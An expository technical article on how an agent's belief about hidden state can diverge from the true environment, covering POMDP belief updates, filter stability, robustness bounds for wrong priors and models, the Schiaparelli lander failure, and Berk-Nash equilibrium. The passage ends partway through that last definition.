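# Detecting when an agent's beliefs about hidden state diverge from the true environment

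## Hidden states, beliefs and what counts as a wrong belief

In control engineering and computer science, an agent is any system that takes in observations and produces actions, such as a warehouse robot or a language model with access to a computer. Few agents observe everything that affects the outcome of their actions. A robot's camera covers one stretch of corridor, and a program that issues a command receives only the text that comes back. The relevant facts that an agent cannot observe directly are the hidden state of its environment. The agent has to act on an estimate of that state, which researchers call its belief. A belief can be wrong for a long time while the agent behaves exactly as it would if the belief were right. Detecting such errors is a problem in spacecraft navigation, robotics and, more recently, work on language-model agents.

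### The standard model

The usual formal model of acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Åström's 1965 work and to the algorithms that Smallwood and Sondik studied in 1973. It became common in artificial intelligence after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it over from operations research. Engineers now use it for robots with noisy sensors, treatment planning when the diagnosis is uncertain, and dialogue systems that must infer what a speaker wants from imperfect speech recognition.

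In words, the model runs as follows. At every step the environment is in one of a set of states. The agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action and not on anything earlier (this is the "Markov" in the name). The agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the new state and the action, and the step yields a reward. The agent never sees the state itself. In symbols, a POMDP consists of:

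- S, the set of states, and A, the set of actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

Most versions add a starting distribution over states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes early rewards count more than late ones. The agent's task is to collect as much discounted reward as it can on average.

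For example, suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel into a room. There are two possible states: the door of the room is open, or it is closed. The robot can look at the door, drive through it, or take a long detour to another entrance. Each look returns a reading of "open" or "closed", which is correct 80% of the time, whether the door is open or closed. The door does not move while the robot looks. The reward is 10 for driving through an open door, −30 for driving into a closed one, and 3 for taking the detour in either state.

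### Updating a belief

In a POMDP, a belief assigns a probability to every state. Kaelbling and colleagues considered keeping only the most probable state, but rejected this because an agent that does not know how unsure it is cannot tell when to stop and look for a landmark. Their robot, navigating an office building, might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Keeping only the most probable state would discard one of these two possibilities.

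When the agent acts and observes, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′ in two steps. The prediction step asks where the action would have taken the environment from each possible state, weighting each by its old probability. The correction step multiplies each result by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales so that everything sums to 1:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

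The denominator is the total probability of the observation under the old belief.

Suppose the robot starts with no idea whether the door is open, so its belief in "open" is 0.5. It looks, and the reading is "open". The prediction step changes nothing, because the door stays put. The correction step gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for closed, which rescale to 0.8 for open. A second "open" reading gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for open and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for closed, which rescale to about 0.94 for open. Each "open" reading multiplies the odds that the door is open by four, so the two readings take them from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1. A "closed" reading would divide them by four. This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one look to the next.

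A robot that estimates whether a door is open, then pushes it, shows what the prediction step is for. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, an exercise that follows the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*, the sensor reads "open" 60% of the time at an open door and 20% of the time at a closed one, so one "open" reading raises the robot's belief that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.75. The robot then pushes, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8, and reads "open" again. The prediction step accounts for the push and raises the belief to 0.95, and the correction step accounts for the second reading and raises it to 0.98. Without the prediction step, the belief would end at 0.90. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their own algorithm omitted the prediction step by accident, and that the result is wrong whenever states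 can change.

A correctly computed belief contains all the information in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state, so the agent could discard its log of past readings without losing anything it needs. If two different histories lead to the same belief, the agent should take the same action after either one.

### The true state, the ideal belief and the agent's belief

The true state is the door's actual position. The ideal belief is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the agent's observations so far, using the correct prior and the correct model of how the door and the sensor behave. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns. "The agent is wrong about the door" can mean that its belief is far from the true state or far from the ideal belief, and the two problems need different remedies.

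Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning*, write the separation down for language models that have to ask questions to solve a problem. They set up two reasoners under the same rules of interaction. An oracle updates by Bayes' rule, and a language model updates by whatever its parameters produce. Both can start an update from the same belief, take the same action and receive the same answer, and the expected gap between the results is what the language model's update costs. (Stating the gap as a number takes a choice of measure, and the choice matters.)

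An agent can calculate correctly and still miss the ideal belief. The textbook chapter *Beliefs* warns that a strong initial belief in the wrong state can spoil estimates even after many observations, and that an update is only as good as its observation and transition models. Suppose the robot's sensor has aged and is now right only 60% of the time, but the robot still assumes 80%. After two "open" readings, the robot applies Bayes' rule correctly and assigns 0.94 to "open", while the ideal belief is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

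Correcting one number would fix that robot's beliefs. Misspecification is worse, because no setting of the assumed model matches the environment, for instance when a state is missing. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example from finance. An agent with only one market state for inflation must treat orderly growth and stagflation as the same condition, so its beliefs can mislead even if they are perfectly consistent. Dixon's own portfolio agent kept assigning a high probability to a state labelled "Crisis" through fairly benign markets. Dixon suggests that the label had come to cover several kinds of general unease, from recession fears to volatile interest rates. Better calibration does not fix misspecification. For the delivery robot, the missing state might be an open door with a trolley parked behind it.

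### False, unwarranted, or both

Here, a belief is warranted if it matches the ideal belief, and false if it puts most of its probability on a state other than the true one. A belief can be unwarranted without being false. Suppose the true state is open, and a robot has a software fault that sometimes makes it record a reading twice and lose the next one. If it reads "open" and then "closed", the ideal probability of "open" returns to 0.5, but the robot has stored "open, open" and assigns "open" a probability of 0.94.

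| Case | Actual readings | Ideal belief in "open" | Robot's belief in "open" | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted and true | open, open | 0.94 | 0.94 | open |
| Warranted but false (bad luck) | open, open | 0.94 | 0.94 | closed |
| Unwarranted but true (good luck) | open, closed | 0.5 | 0.94 | open |
| Unwarranted and false | open, closed | 0.5 | 0.94 | closed |

The robot has the same belief in every row, so it always sets off towards the door, and an observer couldn't tell the cases apart by watching it do so.

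W. K. Clifford's 1877 essay on the ethics of belief describes the lucky case. A shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe that it is sound, and sends it to sea. It sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford held that the owner was just as much to blame, because the fault lay in how the owner came by the belief. The same problem arises in engineering, whether or not one accepts this moral verdict. When the faulty robot has read "open, closed", the door is open half the time, so half of its unwarranted beliefs will look fine to anyone who checks only whether the parcel arrived. Dixon likewise objects to validating agents by their results, because an agent can do well with badly calibrated beliefs, and it can also forecast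 accurately and decide badly.

A detector should therefore catch unwarranted beliefs even when they happen to be true, because the same fault also produces false ones. Warranted but false beliefs are harder to classify. After two "open" readings, a robot that updates correctly believes the door is open with probability 0.94, so it will find the door closed about one time in seventeen. If it were never wrong at 0.94, it would be underconfident. A detector that has only the robot's observations and the correct model can't identify the false cases, because the ideal belief already uses all the information in both. A detector with extra information, such as a second camera or a log of the true state, can identify them. It should stop the robot if its purpose is to prevent collisions, but ignore these cases if its purpose is to find faults in the robot's reasoning, or engineers will spend their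 time repairing an update that works.

### Why the policy carries on

A policy is the rule that turns beliefs into actions. A simple one for the robot is to drive when its belief in "open" is above 0.9, take the detour when it is below 0.1, and look again otherwise. Kaelbling and colleagues split a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which acts on that belief "rather than the state of the world". The true state of the door affects the policy only through observations and the estimator. If a faulty estimator outputs 0.94, the policy therefore acts just as it would if two genuine readings had produced that number.

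The same holds for the agent's reckoning of how well it is doing. To plan over beliefs, the agent scores an action by its average reward across the states it considers possible:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, as if the agent were "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that with a correct model the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the score is the true expected reward. This no longer holds when the belief departs from the ideal. With a belief of 0.94, the robot scores driving at about 7.6, well above the 3 for the detour. If the ideal belief is 0.5, the true expected reward of driving is −10. The robot is also unlikely to discover the error, because an agent that is sure expects to gain little by looking again.

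The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli in this way in October 2016. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, the unit that measured the craft's rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about one second after the parachute opened, longer than engineers had expected. The radar altimeter worked correctly, but the navigation software merged its data with an orientation estimate that the saturated unit had thrown off, and calculated a negative altitude. The computer then took actions that would have been reasonable for a lander on the ground. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, it released the parachute, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the systems meant for the surface. The craft was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h. The belief was both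 false and unwarranted, because a correct model of a descent gives no probability to a position below the surface.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the estimator and the policy as separate parts even in systems that were not built that way. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model on two tasks, one of which was questioning a simulated patient. They held the sequence of questions fixed and changed only what processed the answers, using either the model's own updates or a stronger substitute (hand-written rules or a frontier model). More informative questions went with clearly higher rewards under the substitute, but the link was weak under the model's own updates. The model's updates were wasting good questions, and the reward alone would not have shown where the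 problem was.

### Agents that keep no explicit belief

The delivery robot stores its belief as a number that an engineer can print out, but most learning agents do not. Computing an exact belief requires a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) adds that the exact update becomes intractable when the state space is large or continuous, so planners approximate it even when they have the model. For the same reason, researchers can compute the exact belief as a standard for comparison only in fairly small or specially built tasks. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) use the broader term "agent state" for any summary that an agent updates step by step and acts on. An agent state can be as simple as the last few observations, and a Bayesian belief is a special case.

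Some of these summaries come to resemble beliefs without being trained to do so. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent neural networks to estimate the value of actions in mazes and on simulated hillsides. Such networks carry a vector of internal activations from one step to the next. The researchers separately computed the Bayesian belief, exactly in the mazes and approximately on the hillsides. During training, the activations came to carry more information about that belief, and networks that carried more of it earned higher returns. The activations also came to carry less information about aspects of the state that did not affect the reward. Such a network may therefore hold no usable belief about a fact that never mattered in training, even if it matters a great deal later.

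Language-model agents are further from the textbook design. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe the usual language-model agent as a policy that acts on the text of its history "with no explicit belief over hidden state". Such an agent may act differently after the readings "open, closed" than after "closed, open" because the strings differ, even though both leave the ideal belief that a door that doesn't move is open at exactly 0.5. Chattopadhayay and Halder instead compute the belief in a separate module and show the language model only the result. In their tests, on a standard puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors and on a simulated network attack, this improved both the returns and the calibration of the beliefs. The method needs a POMDP model of the environment in advance, which someone running an agent on the web or in a large codebase does not have.

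A language-model agent's "belief" is partly a way of speaking. Zou and colleagues (2026) call it an analytical abstraction. In 2025 they wrote that a language model encodes its belief only implicitly, in its reasoning text or its activations, and that recovering it precisely is infeasible in practice. Investigators have to infer the belief from the agent's answers to questions, from classifiers trained on its activations, or from its actions, and each of these methods can give a wrong answer. A mismatch between the inferred belief and the true state may therefore be the agent's error or a measurement error.

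## How belief errors build up and when observations correct them

An agent's belief departs from the ideal belief if the agent starts from the wrong prior, assumes a wrong model of the environment or the sensor, or computes the update only approximately. The error then fades, levels off or grows, depending on how much the observations reveal about the hidden state and how quickly the environment changes.

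### A wrong prior

Suppose two robots observe the same stationary door with the 80% sensor. The correct prior probability of "open" is 0.5, and one robot starts there. The other starts at 0.1, perhaps because it learned its prior in a building where people keep the doors shut. Both receive only "open" readings, and each reading multiplies the odds of "open" by four.

| "Open" readings so far | Belief from a prior of 0.5 | Belief from a prior of 0.1 | Gap |
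|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.008 |

The gap between the two robots' probabilities grows after the first reading and shrinks from then on. The first robot's odds stay exactly nine times the second's throughout. The probabilities converge only because both robots' odds become so large that a factor of nine hardly changes the probability.

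A more extreme prior takes longer to overcome. If the second robot starts at one in a million, it needs ten more "open" readings than "closed" ones to get back to even odds. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the lead of correct readings over false ones grows by an average of 0.6 per reading, so this takes about 17 readings. With a prior of zero the robot never recovers, because each "open" reading multiplies its odds by four, which leaves them at zero.

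If a robot assigns zero probability to a door being open, only the prediction step can raise that probability. If its assumed model gives a closed door a 1% chance of opening at each step, the probability of "open" rises from 0 to 0.01 after one step, and sensor readings can then change it. A state stays at zero permanently if it has zero probability in the prior and the transition model makes it unreachable.

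### A wrong model or an approximate update

Now suppose people use the door, so that it changes between open and closed with probability 0.05 at each step, while the robot still assumes the door never moves. The robot reads "open" ten times in a row, and its odds that the door is open reach about a million to one. Then someone closes the door and leaves it shut. The robot again needs about 17 looks to return to even odds.

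With the correct model, the prediction step would pull the belief b back to 0.05 + 0.9b before every reading. Ten "open" readings would raise the belief to only 0.98, and two "closed" readings would then lower it to 0.78 and 0.43. The assumption that the door stays put is right 95% of the time, but the robot becomes overconfident because it repeats the small error at every step.

An error in the assumed sensor model can be harmless in the long run, or it can lead to a confident false belief. The robot with the aged sensor (right 60% of the time, assumed 80%) is overconfident at first, but if the door doesn't move, correct readings still outnumber false ones, and its belief ends up near the truth. If a fault makes the sensor right only 40% of the time, false readings outnumber correct ones, and more observations make the robot's belief worse. After 50 looks at an open door, it will typically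 have 20 "open" readings and 30 "closed" ones, and will put the odds against "open" at about a million to one.

Even an agent with the correct prior and model may be unable to store the ideal belief. A belief over 20 doors has about a million entries, one for each combination of open and closed, so a robot might store one probability per door instead. Suppose a caretaker opens either both of two doors or neither, with equal probability. The robot then stores a 0.5 probability that each door is open, which implies a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations, even though two of them are impossible. If the robot sees for certain that one door is open, the ideal probability that the other is open rises to 1, but the robot's stays at 0.5.

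Particle filters approximate the belief with a set of sampled states. The approximation approaches the exact belief as the number of samples grows. But if no sample falls on the true state, the filter in effect gives that state zero probability.

### When two observers come to agree

Control engineers call the running update of a belief a filter. A filter is stable if the effect of a wrong prior fades as measurements come in. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, define stability by comparing two observers, one with the true prior and one with a wrong prior, who see the same measurements, know the same policy and use the same correct model. The filter is stable if the gap between their beliefs tends to zero for every wrong prior that gives some probability to everything that has some probability under the true prior. This condition excludes the robot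 with a prior of zero.

Versions of the definition differ in how they measure the gap and in whether it must vanish on average or for almost every sequence of readings. The usual measure is total variation, which for a finite set of states is the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 2. In every version, if the filter is stable, the second observer's belief converges to the ideal belief, though not necessarily to the truth.

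Three different conditions guarantee some form of stability. One concerns overlap. The Dobrushin coefficient δ of a model is the overlap between the distributions it gives for the two most dissimilar states: 1 if all states give the same distribution, and 0 if two of them have nothing in common. From one step to the next, the expected gap in total variation is multiplied by at most

(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(O))

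where T is the transition model and O the sensor model. If this product is below 1, the gap shrinks geometrically. For a door that changes 5% of the time, δ(T) is 0.1, and for the 80% sensor δ(O) is 0.4, so the product is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and the condition fails. The door would have to change at least 19% of the time to satisfy it. Oddly, a better sensor makes the condition harder to meet. The reason is visible in the table above, where one informative reading drove the two beliefs further apart before later readings brought them together.

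A condition based on odds shows that the door's filter is nevertheless stable. Kara and Yüksel also measure the gap with the Hilbert metric, which for two states is the difference in log odds. A reading adds the same amount to both observers' log odds, so the difference doesn't change. The prediction step shrinks the difference if every state can lead to every other with a comparable probability and no reading is impossible in any state. For the door that changes 5% of the time, the difference shrinks by at least a tenth per step. The ninefold gap in odds therefore falls to a factor of 1.1 or less within 30 steps, whatever the readings are.

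A door that never moves satisfies neither of these conditions, so correction depends on the sensor. The relevant condition is observability, which requires any two different beliefs about the state to predict different frequencies of readings. With finitely many states, this means the table of sensor probabilities must have as many linearly independent rows as there are states. The 80% sensor and the aged 60% one meet this condition, but a sensor that is right half the time does not. Nor does any sensor with two possible readings if there are three states to tell apart, for example if the door can also be open with a trolley behind it. The guarantee is weaker than the other two because it gives no rate and covers only the belief just before each new reading. Extending it to the belief after the reading requires further conditions.

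Most of this theory was developed for uncontrolled systems. McDonald and Yüksel (2022), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, point out that the results do not automatically carry over to an agent that acts, because its actions depend on all its past readings and change what happens next. The overlap condition still holds under any policy because δ(T) takes the worst case over all actions. All three conditions assume that the agent's actions do not affect the sensor's quality, so they do not cover agents whose actions cut off the informative readings.

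### The value of observation

Filter stability deals with a wrong prior under a correct model. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, allow the model to be wrong as well, and ask how far the agent's belief can drift from the ideal one. They measure the gap by the KL divergence from the ideal belief b to the agent's belief b̂:

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σₛ b(s) ln(b(s) ÷ b̂(s))

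This is zero if the beliefs are the same, and infinite if the agent gives zero probability to a state that the ideal belief allows. They use the same measure for errors in the assumed model. From any state, the true and assumed distributions differ by at most ε_T over next states and at most ε_O over readings.

The value of observation, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the readings separate beliefs. (It is not the discount factor, which the control papers below call β.) Each belief predicts a distribution of readings, and γ is the largest number such that, for any two beliefs, the total variation between their predictions is at least γ times the total variation between the beliefs. If γ is 1, no reading can occur in two different states, so each reading reveals the state. If γ is 0, some two different beliefs predict the same distribution of readings, so the readings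 can't separate them. A sensor that reveals the true state with probability 1 − e, and otherwise reports a state at random, has γ = 1 − e. The 80% door sensor is equivalent to one that reveals the state 60% of the time and otherwise reports a state at random, so its γ is 0.6. The aged sensor's γ is 0.2.

Even-Dar and colleagues do not let the agent simply apply Bayes' rule with its inaccurate model, because it might give a possible state a negligible probability and be unable to recover. After each ordinary update, the agent instead mixes in a little of the uniform distribution:

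new belief = (1 − ε_U) × ordinary update + ε_U × uniform distribution

With N states, every state then keeps a probability of at least ε_U ÷ N. For the robot that wrongly assumed the door never moves, a mixing weight of 0.1 turns b into 0.05 + 0.9b, which is also the correct prediction step for a door that changes 5% of the time. However, mixing also makes a correct belief less certain.

The proof follows the expected gap through one step, averaging over the readings that the true environment produces:

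- The correction step adds at most ε_O, for the error in the sensor model. It also subtracts the KL divergence between the true distribution of the next reading and the one the agent predicted.
- The prediction step adds at most ε_T.
- Mixing in the uniform distribution adds at most ε_U ln N.

The subtracted term is what keeps the error in check. An agent whose belief is far from the ideal one expects the wrong readings, and the worse its expectations, the more an average reading corrects it. The value of observation turns this into an inequality: if γ is well above zero, a large gap between beliefs forces a large gap between predicted readings. Writing Z(t) for the expected gap at step t, the result is

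Z(t+1) ≤ Z(t) + ε − αZ(t)²

where ε = ε_T + ε_U ln N + 3γ√ε_O collects the errors that each step can add, and α = γ² ÷ (2 ln²(N ÷ ε_U)) sets the strength of the correction. The two balance when αZ² equals ε, so the limit is

√(ε ÷ α) = ln(N ÷ ε_U) × √(2ε) ÷ γ

An agent that starts close enough to the ideal belief stays within this limit on average. Otherwise, it eventually gets arbitrarily close to the limit.

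For example, suppose there are 10 states, a transition error ε_T of 0.001 nats and an exactly known sensor. This error is small, roughly that of assuming a door changes 6% of the time when it changes 5% of the time. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest a mixing weight of ε_T ÷ ln N, here about 0.0004, which makes ε equal to 0.002. With γ = 0.9, α is about 0.004 and the limit is about 0.71 nats. Their simplified formula, which has looser constants, gives 1.94. If the ideal belief gave one state a probability of 1, a gap of 0.71 nats would mean that the agent gave that state a probability of 0.49.

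With γ = 0.1 and everything else the same, the limit is about 6.4 nats. An agent that ignored its readings and always gave each of the 10 states probability 0.1 would never be more than ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the ideal belief. The limit is therefore no use for the poor sensor, though the agent's actual belief may be much closer to the ideal. In this example, the limit is below 2.30 nats only if γ is above about 0.28.

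| γ | Transition error ε_T | Sensor-model error ε_O | Limit on the expected gap, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 2.5 |

Making the transition model ten times more accurate lowers the limit less than tenfold, because the limit depends on the square root of the error. The limit is far more sensitive to errors in the sensor model, because an agent that misjudges its sensor misinterprets the readings that should correct its beliefs. An error of 0.001 in the sensor model raises the limit from 0.71 to 4.7, even though the sensor is as informative as before.

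Because the recursion squares the gap, the guaranteed correction also shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. With γ = 0.9, a reading reduces a gap of 2.30 nats by at least 0.021 nats on average. At a gap of 0.71 nats, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.002 nats, which just offsets what the model errors add. On this analysis, a small model error leaves a small permanent error in the belief, and more observations of the same kind will not remove it.

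The result also covers environments that are not quite Markovian because some outside influence slightly changes the transition probabilities from step to step. One example is a door that people use more at lunchtime, provided the variation stays within ε_T. Even-Dar and colleagues leave open what happens when the readings are informative in most states but not in a few. Their γ is determined by the worst pair of beliefs, so a single pair of indistinguishable states reduces it to zero and the guarantee no longer holds, even if the agent rarely visits those states.

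### Correction by the environment's own dynamics

The belief can also improve without sensor readings. Boyen and Koller's *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998), as Even-Dar and colleagues describe it, considers an agent that knows its environment exactly but has to store its belief in a compressed form, like the robot that keeps one probability per door. Each compression adds an error. Boyen and Koller assume that the environment mixes rapidly, meaning that its state soon depends very little on where it started. Each prediction step then shrinks the existing error by a constant factor.

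If every step removes a fraction κ of the gap and adds at most ε, the gap settles at or below ε ÷ κ. For a door that has a 5% chance of changing at each step, κ is at least 0.1. If each step adds at most 0.002 nats, the gap settles at or below 0.02, much lower than the 0.71 above. This correction is proportional to the gap, while Even-Dar and colleagues could guarantee only a correction proportional to the gap's square.

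Mixing makes old information irrelevant, which removes correct information along with errors. If a door changes half the time, errors about its last position disappear at the next step, but so does all knowledge of it, and the belief before each reading is always 0.5. If a door never moves, κ is zero and the dynamics correct no errors. Even-Dar and colleagues see a practical advantage in relying on observations, since an engineer can often add or upgrade sensors but may be unable to make the environment mix faster. They also state that their theorem extends to an agent with both a wrong model and a compressed belief, but omit the proof for lack of space.

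### The cost of acting on the wrong belief

Even a small error in an agent's belief may lead it to take a disastrous action, so a bound on the error does not by itself bound the damage. Even-Dar and colleagues give this as the reason their result does not extend directly to planning. Control theorists, who usually minimise costs rather than maximise rewards, have instead bounded the extra cost that an agent incurs by following the policy that would be best if its wrong assumptions were true.

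For a wrong prior, Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove that the extra discounted cost is at most

2 × c × (total variation between the priors) ÷ (1 − β)

where c is the largest cost of a single step. For a wrong transition model and a known sensor, Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove a bound of

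2 × c × β × (largest total variation between the transition models) ÷ (1 − β)²

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 and β is 0.9, so no policy's total cost can exceed 10. Using a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.5 is an error of 0.2 in total variation and adds at most 4 to the cost. Assuming that the door changes 6% of the time instead of 5% is an error of only 0.02, but the bound on the extra cost is still 3.6. With β = 0.99, the maximum total cost is 100. The bound for the prior rises to 40, and the bound for the model rises to 396, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum. The model bound grows faster because the agent starts from its prior only once but uses its transition model at every step, and the consequences carry forward.

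Total variation counts a robot at 1.000 metres and a robot at 1.001 metres as being in completely different states. A model estimated from samples of a continuous quantity therefore generally doesn't converge to the truth in total variation, however many samples there are. It does converge weakly, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function approaches its true value. Kara and Yüksel found that weak convergence is not enough, in general, to make the extra cost disappear.

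Their counterexample for priors has a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, the sensor reports the state exactly, and otherwise it returns a random number. The agent is scored on the squared error of its estimate. Its wrong prior divides the interval into narrow stripes, with double the correct density in every other stripe and none in the rest. As the stripes get narrower, this prior converges to the correct one, but it still gives zero probability to half of the possible states. The agent therefore always dismisses a reading in an empty stripe as noise, and it puts too much trust in readings from the other stripes. Its expected squared error tends to 2/27, about 19% above the best possible value of 1/16.

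Kara and Yüksel's counterexample for transition models has a different outcome. The true state jumps at random between 1 and −1 forever. In the wrong model, the first jump lands very slightly short of 1 or −1, and the state then moves to 0 and stays there. The sensor returns pure noise, and the agent's cost at each step is again the square of its error. Both models recommend guessing 0 at every step after the first, so the agent loses nothing by using the wrong one. But with β = 0.9, it expects a total cost of nearly 0.9 and incurs 9, and moving the landing point closer to 1 or −1 does not close this gap. Comparing the agent's predicted costs with its actual costs would reveal the error, but comparing its actions with the optimal ones would not.

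The positive results rule out such cases by requiring smoothness. If a small change in the state causes only a small change in the distribution of readings, as when the sensor adds Gaussian noise to a position, then the extra cost goes to zero as the wrong prior or model converges weakly to the true one. The theorems also require bounded, continuous costs, a compact set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and the action. Models must converge along sequences of nearby states and actions as well as at each fixed state and action. These results give no rate of convergence, so an engineer cannot use them to work out how good a model has to be.

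Neither kind of result accounts for a filter that corrects itself along the way. McDonald and Yüksel split the loss from a wrong prior into three costs at a chosen step n. The first is a transient cost from taking different actions than the optimal policy before step n. The second arises if those actions have left the agent in a worse position than the optimal policy would have. The third comes from the error that remains in the agent's belief from step n onwards. Filter stability reduces only this third cost. For example, a belief that becomes nearly perfect by the tenth step can't prevent the delivery robot from driving into a closed door at the second.

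Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, quantify the case in which the agent may be wrong about its prior, its transition model and its sensor at the same time. They distinguish two situations. In policy transfer, the agent knows the true model and computes its belief correctly, but follows a policy designed for an approximate model. In the misspecified case, the agent knows only the approximate model and uses it both to choose actions and to update its belief. The misspecified case is the usual one in practice, for instance when the model is learned from data.

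The theorem for the misspecified case assumes a compact state space of diameter D, a compact action set, and bounded, continuous costs. The cost may differ between two states by at most k times the distance between them. Under both models, the distribution of the next belief must vary continuously with the present belief and the action. The true model must also be regular enough to yield a coefficient K that limits how much a gap between two beliefs can grow in one step, and βK must be below 1.

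Demirci and colleagues measure that gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one belief into the other. At each step, the expected gap is at most the error from one update with the wrong model plus K times the previous gap. If K is below 1, the long-run average gap is at most that error divided by 1 − K, which has the same form as the ceiling ε ÷ κ in a rapidly mixing environment.

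With L = k ÷ (1 − βK), the extra cost is then at most

2L × [β ÷ (1 − β)² + 1 ÷ ((1 − β)(1 − βK))] × m + L × D × (3 − 2δ(O)) ÷ (1 − βK) × p

where p is the total variation between the true and assumed priors, and m is 1.5D times the sum of the total variations between the true and assumed transition models and sensor models. The first term in the square brackets is the price of a policy designed for the wrong model, which the agent would pay even with a perfect filter. The second is the price of running the wrong filter. Both multiply the same model error, so the wrong filter makes the bound larger but does not change how fast it falls as the model improves. If the criterion is the long-run average cost and K is below 1 for both models, the prior drops out of the bound entirely.

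The bound is loose for the door. If the door changes 30% of the time, which gives K = 0.88 with the 80% sensor, and the agent assumes 31%, then with β = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 the bound is about 40, although the agent cannot lose more than 10. Kara and Yüksel's older bound for the same error is 3.6. The newer theorem is useful where the older one does not apply, because it allows for errors in the sensor model and, if the sensor is smooth, can measure errors in the transition model by Wasserstein distance. By that measure, a program that rounds a robot's position to the nearest centimetre has a nearly correct model, whereas in total variation its model would be as wrong as possible.

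The requirement that βK be below 1 also limits which environments qualify. For the door that changes only 5% of the time, K is 1.98, so the theorem applies only if β is below about 0.5, which means the agent barely looks beyond the next step or two. K falls as the environment mixes faster, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for hidden facts that seldom change.

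## How acting on a wrong belief can keep it in place

The results on filter stability assume that the agent's actions do not affect how informative its readings are, but they often do. The agent's belief determines its actions, which determine what it observes next, so a false belief can keep the agent from observing evidence that the belief is wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot serves the same room every day, and the door is always open. On the first day it looks at the door until its belief in "open" is above 0.9 or below 0.1. With the 80% sensor, 16 robots out of 17 will reach 0.94 and drive through. The other one will get two more "closed" readings than "open" ones, reach 0.06, and take the detour, from which it can't see the door. If it assumes that the door never moves, its belief will still be 0.06 the next morning, so it will take the detour every day and earn 3 a day instead of 10.

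The opposite error would last one day, because a robot that wrongly believes a door is open drives into it and finds out. A false belief persists when acting on it yields no evidence about whether it is true. The robot on the detour correctly calculated its belief of 0.06 from its readings, so the fault is in its policy. It would lose little by looking once more, and would gain 7 a day if it found the door open, so a robot that planned several days ahead would check again from time to time.

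### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent can also get stuck on a wrong belief because its model is misspecified. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) ask where behaviour can settle if an agent learns by Bayes' rule but none of the models it considers is true. The name combines Nash equilibrium, in which every player's beliefs are correct, with the statistician Berk's 1966 work on Bayesian learning under a wrong model.

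For a single agent, the definition runs as follows. The agent considers a set of models, each labelled by a parameter θ. Model θ gives a probability Q_θ(y | x) to each consequence y of each action x, and the true probability is Q(y | x). The agent's strategy σ takes action x with probability σ(x). The misfit of a model is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the agent takes:

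K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × KL(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x))

The strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief about θ meets two conditions:

- every action that the strategy uses has the highest expected payoff under that belief;
- the belief gives probability only to values of θ that minimise K(σ, θ).

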